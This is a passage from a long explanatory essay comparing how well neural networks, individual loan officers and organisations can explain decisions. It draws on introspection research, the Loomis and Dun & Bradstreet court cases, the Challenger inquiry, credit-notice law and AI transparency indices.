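The readers knew what had shaped their view of the candidate's intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as good (0.98). On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were nearly worthless, and they made much the same mistakes as the outsiders. Each correlation covers only five influences, so the exact figures are unreliable, but readers and outsiders gave similar answers on all four judgements.

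Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a person's report of their reasons shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone who knows the situation only in outline. Anyone could guess that a bank refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, so when a loan officer correctly gives that reason, it is weak evidence that she knows her own reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, and people may have been right that another mattered more. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of the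 job study concluded that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that such interpretations confuse the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair, found the last one softest and chose it, without knowing that its position made it seem softer. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the loan applicant much. If an accent made the officer uneasy, the officer could describe that unease accurately without mentioning the accent, which is what the applicant wants to know about.

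### Defending the wrong photograph

The stockings experiment shows an influence on a group, but not that any particular shopper gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect false reasons given by individuals. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

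People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they identified in interviews afterwards raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. More time helped somewhat, but even people with unlimited time missed most of the swaps.

Their explanations of the wrong photograph were as detailed, confident and emotional as their explanations of the right one. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman but was then shown a dark-haired one might say he had picked her for her dark hair. Others described the face they had chosen, so they still remembered something of their real preference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would notice such a swap.

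Other researchers have repeated the result, but detection rates vary a good deal. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which used a computer version in Singapore, people noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps immediately. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which altered people's ratings instead, they detected 40.5 per cent of 264 changes. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports detection rates of 34 per cent for neutral faces and 18 per cent for sad ones, including swaps that people identified only afterwards.

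A more serious challenge is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two computer experiments. In the one with colour photographs, 41 people reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once, and afterwards they could pick out 83 per cent of those they had not mentioned. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

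The evidence is less clear for black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. The 23 people who saw them later picked out only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. They also wrongly picked out about 9 per cent of the rounds without a swap, so some of the 29 per cent were probably guesses. Their pupils widened after unreported swaps, but that can't show whether they consciously noticed. Grassi and colleagues also left out the card trick and used eight swaps instead of three, which gave people more chances to become suspicious. Their results make it likely that the original figure of 13 per cent understates how much people notice, but don't show by how much.

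Someone who notices the swap and plays along is not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe their own explanations. But anyone who relies on the explanation is misled either way. For example, a loan officer who is unsure why she refused an application may feel awkward admitting it and offer a reason she knows she made up.

The most striking false explanations come from a few patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half then sees one side of the view and controls the opposite hand, but usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he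 said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The half of the brain that answered had not seen the snow, so it explained the shovel with what it had seen. The researchers knew the real cause and that the speaker had no access to it. But such patients are very rare, and their answers can't show how often people with intact brains explain their actions without access to the real cause.

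### Choices that people can describe

People report their reasons much more accurately when they choose by comparing listed features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen and traffic. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, as in a linear score, and then asked the person to report the weights.

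The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study, in which people chose between films. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

The participants also passed Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test. The researchers showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. The participants' own reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in weights as these guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants evidently knew something that an onlooker couldn't work out from their choices. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which suggests that the participants weren't relying on memories of similar choices.

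Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated people partly because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Only 40 per cent of these participants did. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature. Participants were worse at reporting which method they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it entirely right, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

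Accuracy also varied greatly from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate. The investigator therefore can't judge the loan officer's account by how well she thinks she knows herself. She could instead give the officer 100 invented applications and compare the weights. The results might look like this:

| Feature | Weight the officer reports | Weight estimated from her decisions |
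|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Years at address | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.2 |

The correlation is 0.97, better than the averages in the study, even though the officer left out the postcode. A high correlation means an account is right overall, but the applicant may care most about the one item that is wrong.

The study also made introspection fairly easy. The researchers showed participants the features in a table and told them to pay attention to how they chose, whereas the stockings on the counter had no labels marking their position. Morris and colleagues expect that people may find it harder to report less explicit influences, and may prefer not to know about their social biases. Their evidence is therefore more relevant to an officer working through a form than to one who meets the applicant and dislikes her manner.

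People can also report reasoning they do in conscious steps, such as mental arithmetic. A loan officer who divides an applicant's debts by their income and compares the result with a limit can usually describe the calculation. Her account is more reliable if she thinks aloud while working, because people forget or invent some of their reasoning when they reconstruct it afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can report the intermediate results of their thinking, but warn against mistaking these for the whole process. An acquaintance told them he had remembered his mother's maiden name by thinking of his uncle's surname, but this did not explain how he had remembered the surname.

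Professional training also makes reports more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson cite studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers were partly right about how much weight they gave to different facts. They suspect that these people were mainly remembering rules they had learned. One could test this by asking a stockbroker which weights he uses and which he thinks the broker next to him uses, then comparing both answers with his own decisions. They suspect that the two answers might fit equally well, in which case his report could be accurate without showing any special knowledge of himself.

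Stating a reason can also change what a person does next. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues that people who give a reason often commit themselves to it and try to act on it. An officer who says she refused an applicant because his debts exceeded half a year's income may feel bound to refuse the next applicant with such debts. Her explanation would then help to predict her later decisions, even if it was false about the first one. The Singapore study found a small effect of this kind. After explaining a choice, people came to prefer the face they believed they had chosen, even if they had actually chosen the other. This preference was present minutes later but gone after days or weeks. The commitment may last longer at a bank, where colleagues can hold the officer to what she said.

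### Expertise without an explanation

The officer's feeling may come from long experience, even if the officer can't explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this tacit knowledge. For example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Chess masters are thought to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, so a good move occurs to them before they have calculated anything. Experienced fire commanders usually think of one plausible plan rather than compare several. They imagine how it would go and change it if they foresee a problem.

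Nurses in a unit for newborn babies could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them in detail about particular cases and listed the warning signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The list became the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that good practical judgement can't be reduced to rules. The example of the nurses suggests that researchers can sometimes write down more of this judgement than the experts expect, but nobody has shown that the list contains everything the nurses respond to.

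Kahneman and Klein started from opposite positions. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied its successes. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that really do predict the outcome, even if nobody can name them.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

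A baby with an infection probably shows early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether she read them correctly. But a share's price already reflects most public information about it, so a trader has few reliable cues to learn. In a review that Kahneman and Klein cite, livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts showed expertise, while stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff did poorly. Someone may also be expert in only part of a job. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

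Confidence is a bad guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Even after the training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

The loan officer only partly meets the two conditions. Debts and irregular income predict default, but job losses and illness make individual cases hard to predict. She may wait years to learn how a loan turned out, and she never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. Her mistakes can even seem to confirm her intuition. If she charges higher interest to people she distrusts, more of them may default because of the interest. Kahneman and Klein mention a similar case, an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients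 would develop typhoid and infected them by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

The bank can test the officer's intuition without understanding it. For a trial period, she could record whether she has a bad feeling about each application, while the bank makes its decisions without using her notes. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans, including 200 that she had a bad feeling about. If 24 of those 200 borrowers default (12 per cent) but only 32 of the other 800 do (4 per cent), her feeling helps to predict default. The bank could test a network's predictions in the same way, even if nobody can interpret the network.

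The bank should also compare the officer's predictions with those of a simple formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. The statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case. Even if the officer beats the formula, the applicant may still object to the cue she relies on. Her bad feelings could predict default because they follow accents, which may happen to correlate with income at this bank.

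### Giving the same file to someone else

An application may be decided partly by things that are not in the file. Kahneman and Klein note that people who judge the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated the weight each clinician gave to each scale, then used these weights as a formula to judge new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgements it copied.

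This is possible because a formula applies the same weights every time. Suppose the officer would usually rate an application's risk at 60 out of 100, but she adds 10 on a bad day and subtracts 10 on a good one. If the bank refuses everyone above 65, the applicant is refused only on her bad days. A formula with her usual weights always gives 60, so the applicant always gets the loan.

Organisations can measure such differences with a noise audit, in which several professionals independently judge the same cases. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their 2021 book *Noise*. When two underwriters set a premium for the same case, the typical difference was 55 per cent of their average. If their average was £10,000, one would charge £7,250 and the other £12,750. The company's executives had expected a difference of about 10 per cent.

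If a second officer would have approved the application, the applicant's debts can't fully explain the refusal, because both officers would have seen the same debts. The applicant would also need to know why the first officer gave them more weight, or what was different that day, but she may never have thought to ask who else could have read her file.

An investigator can rerun a network on the same application and get the same number. She can't do this with the officer, who may remember the file and will be in a different mood. She could slip the application into the officer's work several times under different names, but she would learn only roughly how often the officer refuses it. Perhaps the officer refuses it 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of the time if the income is £5,000 higher. The investigator would need about 40 copies of each version to detect that difference reliably,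 and the officer would surely notice.

The bank can reduce the noise by averaging several independent judgements. If four officers rate the application without talking to each other, their average will vary randomly by about half as much as a single rating. But the applicant will then have four people to ask for reasons, none of whom made the decision alone.

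## Getting an explanation from an organisation

Suppose the bank's credit committee refused the loan, and the bank sends the applicant a letter saying only that she did not meet its lending criteria. The bank may know exactly why the committee refused and prefer not to tell her. Or each person involved may know only their own part, so that nobody at the bank could explain the whole decision. She would get the same letter in both cases. A court can order the bank to disclose an explanation only if someone there has one.

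### Secrets that the law protects

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it or have easy access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The points in a lender's scoring formula can easily meet all three conditions. A rival who learned the formula could copy it without paying for the research behind it. Lenders may also fear that applicants who knew the formula would try to game it, but that fear can't justify secrecy for every score, since SCHUFA now publishes the points it uses.

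The best-known critic of such secrecy is the American law professor Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* appeared in 2015. The title also refers to the black box that records data in an aircraft. Pasquale argues that people know less and less about how companies use the records they collect, even as those records cover more of what people do. A lender may know where an applicant shops without her knowing how this affects her score. Open Forum's *The Pursuit of Reasons in the Age of Algorithmic Authority* summarises his worry that our culture largely accepts knowing little about decisions with direct consequences.

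Pasquale distinguishes three ways of hiding information. Real secrecy blocks access to it, for example with a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people to keep quiet, for example through a confidentiality clause in a bank employee's contract. Obfuscation buries the facts, for example by answering a request with millions of pages. Some complexity is therefore deliberate, and a company could remove it.

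He proposes "qualified transparency", in which inspectors or auditors see the details and keep them confidential. This largely answers the objection about rivals. It helps less if the inspectors can see all the details but still can't explain the refusal.

### A prison sentence and a secret score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk-scoring tool that Rudin criticised. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

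The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He imposed two consecutive sentences totalling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check whether the scores were accurate. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors. An expert for the defence testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and neither could settle the question because the method was secret. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, while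 the state believed that COMPAS only compared men with other men.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could dispute both the answers and the scores. This protects a defendant against errors in the answers. The list recorded 12 prior arrests, and if the true number had been two, Loomis could have proved it. But he could not have argued that the formula gave arrests too much weight, or found out whether the correction would lower his score.

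The justices also relied on the trial judge's later assurance that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores. The judge was reporting what had influenced him, and people in the experiments described earlier often got such reports wrong. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The concession suggests that the other factors could justify the sentence, but not that they alone produced it.

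The ruling did restrict how judges may use COMPAS in future. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the company has kept its weighting secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

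Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about COMPAS, but the court refused over her objection. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The required warnings alert judges to missing information but don't provide it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

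### A refused phone contract

European judges dealt with secrecy differently in a case about a much smaller loss. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the score the agency showed her indicated very good credit. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it argued that the rest was a trade secret.

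An Austrian court decided in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, found that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing more. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) describes this as a general difficulty with rights over data. A person has to identify the responsible company, prove what it did, find a court that will take the case and get the judgment enforced.

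CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to decide what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it owed her the data it had used about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. To check this information, the expert said, she would also need a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the EU's highest court whether the law entitled her to all of this.

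In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so a merely plausible account isn't enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which a complex formula or a description of every step would not be. A company must still explain the process even if it is complex. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, in which the company tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

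An agency can give such an explanation even for a neural network that it doesn't understand. But somebody has to check that the explanation comes from the system that made the decision. CK had good reason to doubt this, because the score she had seen didn't fit the refusal. The judges held that if that score differed from the assessment behind the refusal, the agency had to explain the difference.

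They also rejected Austria's general rule that a customer has no right of access where access would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. If the bank claimed that its scoring formula was secret, a judge could read the formula in private and confirm that the applicant's postcode had lowered her score. The judge could then order the bank to tell her so without revealing the exact points. In Loomis's case, nobody outside the company had compared the formula with his score.

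### When nobody in the organisation knows

Showing the secret to a judge only helps if it contains an explanation. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to determine who is responsible. It can be just as hard to find out why the decision was made. At the bank, a clerk enters the applicant's income, an analyst chooses which debts to count, and the risk department sets the limits. The committee then votes on a two-page summary written by someone who isn't at the meeting. As with the pencil, an investigator can often piece together the explanation by asking each person involved.

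Voting adds another difficulty, because a group can reach a decision without agreeing on any reason for it. Suppose the bank lends only to people who have both an adequate income and a sound credit history, and the committee's three members judge the application as follows.

| Member | Is her income adequate? | Is her history sound? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Brown | Yes | No | Refuse |
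| Clarke | No | Yes | Refuse |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Refuse** |

Each member has applied the bank's rule correctly. Yet a majority finds her income adequate, a majority finds her history sound, and a majority refuses the loan. If she asks whether her income or her history was the reason, two of the three members will say that her income was adequate, and two will say that her history was sound.

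The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no voting method can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions and treats all members alike and all questions alike. The bank could avoid the conflict by letting members vote only on the two conditions and deriving the result from those votes. With the same file and opinions, the committee would then have approved the loan. The voting procedure is therefore part of the explanation, although the applicant's file would not show it.

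If each of the six answers were decided by a coin toss, 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent, would produce this conflict. The conflict is probably rarer in practice, because members who read the same file tend to agree.

Anyone who has the table can explain the refusal completely and tell the applicant what would have reversed it. If she had convinced Clarke that her income was adequate, he would have voted for the loan and she would have got it. Convincing Brown about her history would have worked too. But if the minutes record only a refusal by two votes to one, the investigator has to rely on what three people remember of their reasons.

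### What investigators recovered after the Challenger disaster

Investigators with enough time and authority can reconstruct decisions in far larger organisations. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission under William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets. The rubber seals in the joint, called O-rings, worked badly in the cold. The commission then investigated why NASA had launched on such a cold day.

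The commission learned of a telephone conference the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Only people who had been present for that discussion could tell the commission what happened. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, against the views of their engineers. Other testimony established that the officials who gave NASA's final approval had not known about the engineers' original advice.

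The earlier history came from documents, including a July 1985 memo in which the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that people could die if the joint failed.

The commission also found a link between cold and seal damage that the people on the call had missed. They had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals, and had seen no clear pattern. The commission included the flights without damage, and found that seals had been damaged on all 4 flights at 63°F or below but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody had combined them before the launch.

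The records left more room for disagreement about motives. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal, because the shuttle kept returning safely. She did not think that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Documents and testimony can establish who knew what and when, but they are weaker evidence of why someone found a risk acceptable.

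The commission and its staff interviewed more than 160 people and examined about 122,000 pages of documents. No one will investigate a refused loan that thoroughly, so most applicants depend on what lenders are required to tell them.

### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives people who are refused credit a right to reasons, whether a person, a committee or a program made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, requires the principal reasons but no particular number.

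*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, published by America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. A US bank therefore couldn't give "you did not meet our lending criteria" as its reason for rejecting an applicant. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

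Such a notice can be accurate and still mislead. The committee of three could list both income and credit history, since each led one member to vote against the applicant. She would not learn that a majority had found each acceptable.

The staff who write these notices may not know the reasons either. BankersOnline's *Selecting Reasons For Adverse Action*, an older trade article, describes some lenders who simply "know" that a borrower isn't creditworthy, and advises them to think harder until they work out how they know. This could uncover the real cue, as the interviews with the nurses did, or produce an invented reason. In other cases, a clerk has to choose the reasons without knowing what the loan officer was thinking.

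The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using complex models must give applicants specific reasons, as other lenders must, and that a model's complexity is no defence. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the bureau's published interpretation, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B and still applies in December 2026.

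According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 also remove the regulation's "effects test". Under this test, a lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage. NCLC, a consumer law centre critical of the change, says the regulator is asserting that the Act does not cover such cases. If a bank refuses an applicant for "length of residence", she still has a right to be told that reason. But she may now find it harder to object that the factor mostly excludes people of a certain national origin.

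In the EU, the right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't cover decisions that an officer makes on a hunch or a committee reaches through debate. The right may still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

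For consumer loans, the European Union's newer *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) goes further. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the customer can request human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of its logic and risks, according to the text reproduced by Lawplayer. The right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so it should also cover a committee that reads a network's score before voting. By early December 2026 the rules had applied for barely two weeks, so courts had not had time to settle what counts as a clear explanation.

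### How much AI developers disclose

A bank that rents a language model can tell its customers only as much about the model as the developer tells the bank. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions, such as where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and who tested the model before release. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

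Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, a category that covers its size and architecture.

Some of the fall may have occurred because the researchers changed the questions in 2025 and made several harder. But evidence also suggests that companies have become less open. AI21 Labs revealed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the index fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, so a bank that chooses its supplier carefully may be able to get more information than the public can.

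A company can release a model's weights without being open about how it made the model. Anyone can download models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the two companies scored only 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Some releases are fuller, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo models and a Swiss national model whose makers published its weights, data and training code.

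### Secret and complex at once

If a developer answered all 100 questions, an investigator would know a great deal about how the company made, tested and sold the model. But the questions don't cover why the model gives a particular answer, and the developer probably couldn't fully explain that. Alibaba discloses little about how it makes its models, yet Cammarata could study the neurons of one of them because its weights are public.

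Secrecy and complexity can therefore occur separately or together.

| | Someone can explain the decision | Nobody can fully explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders have access** | SCHUFA's published points | A network with public weights |
| **Outsiders have no access** | A committee with full but confidential minutes | A supplier's secret network |

When a bank rents a secret network, the applicant faces both obstacles, and the secrecy can hide the fact that nobody can explain the network's decision. The bank's contract may forbid it to look inside the network, and the supplier may not understand the network either. But if the bank refuses to explain because of a trade secret, the applicant may reasonably assume that it has an explanation. The European procedure could correct this, because the company has to give the court the information it wants to protect. A judge who receives a million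 weights and no account of what they do will see that the protected information contains no explanation.

The judge could then appoint an expert, bound by a duty of confidentiality, to run altered versions of the application through the network. The expert would have to confirm that this was the network that had refused the loan. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote code to cheat in emissions tests, and that Uber's app identified users who seemed to be working for regulators. The expert should therefore ask for the copy of the network that the bank used on the day it refused the loan, enter the original application first, and check that the result matches the score in the bank's records.

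## Comparing the three, and deciding what to demand of each

The table compares the network, the loan officer and the committee on six tests, assuming that the investigator has a copy of the network and can see the bank's records.

| Test | Network | Loan officer | Committee or bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone inspect the internals? | Yes, down to the last number, but nobody knows what much of it means | No | Partly, through files, minutes and witnesses |
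| Can someone rerun the decision with one fact changed? | Yes, as often as needed | Only roughly, with many invented or disguised applications | Rarely, unless the minutes record each member's reasons |
| Does the same application get the same result twice? | Yes from the same copy of a risk network, but not always from a retrained one or from a language model | Often not | It depends on who attends and how they vote |
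| How accurate is the decider's own account? | A risk network gives none, and language models often omit what swayed them | Fairly accurate for listed features, poor for influences she didn't notice | Accurate if the bank kept full records and discloses them |
| Can someone compel an answer? | Only from the company that uses it | Yes, her employer or a court can question her | Yes, though trade secrets may limit what the applicant sees |
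| Can someone hold the decider to the answer? | Only by testing and changing it | Yes, colleagues can object when she departs from it | Yes, through courts, regulators and published rules |

The network does best on the tests that need access and repetition, and worst on those that need somebody to take responsibility for the result. In practice the applicant is dealing with both a network and an organisation, because a bank chose the network, set the risk limit and sent the letter. The applicant could have repeatable tests of the network and an answer from the bank, provided that the bank keeps the copy of the network it used and lets somebody test it.

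### The case for one standard

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers don't meet this standard either. A judge can explain that a defendant's record outweighed his remorse, but not how her brain arrived at that weighting. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, because only the trial judge saw the witness. The paper also quotes a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for an unshaven one.

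The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining what something does by its physical make-up, by its design, and by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, people accept those reasons without asking which of her neurons fired. "Her debts were too high" is the same kind of explanation. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms' decisions to be explained at this level too, for example by saying how heavily each factor counted or what would have to change for the outcome to differ. A car insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

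They support a right to explanation and expect several objections to treating people and machines alike. One is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's ruling can affect a whole country, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. Another is that nobody can punish a machine. They answer that penalties exist to counteract people's motives for behaving badly, and that machines have no such motives.

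A third objection is that committee members have to justify their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good reasons. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even an empty one like having to make copies. A refusal letter that gives an empty reason may likewise satisfy some applicants.

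This is a good argument against insisting on an account of every weight, but a weaker one for asking little of networks. If officers and networks are equally opaque, a bank could also treat them equally by asking more of its officers. Zerilli and colleagues want demanding checks on both people and machines when the stakes are high. They also accept that machines might deserve a stricter standard if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

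### Two situations that call for more

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a stricter standard for machines is justified in two kinds of situation. One is when the design may be at fault. In 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor made the nose seem too high and an automatic system pushed it down. If we treat the system as a rational agent, we can say it pushed the nose down because it believed the nose was too high. But to change the design, engineers also needed to know that it relied heavily on one sensor.

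The bank would have a similar problem if its form sent the network monthly instead of yearly income. "Refused because of low income" would accurately describe what the network did, but somebody would still have to check the connection between the form and the network.

In the other situation, a network's internal features match nothing people have words for. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine an image classifier that takes the seventh power of one pixel's value, divides it by the cube of another's, and multiplies the result by a third value and the cube root of a fourth. Nobody can translate this calculation into a belief about dogs. Explanation tools may offer a readable approximation, but they argue that we can't verify whether it captures a feature we don't understand. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such networks we have to rely instead on explanations of the design.

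This second argument is less convincing. We can test an approximation by its predictions, even if we can't compare it with the feature directly. And if the bank's network were like this, a description of its layers and training data wouldn't explain the refusal either. That seems a better reason to avoid using the network for refusals than to ask for its design. The recent work on readable neurons also suggests that such networks may be rarer than they seemed when Günther and Kasirzadeh wrote.

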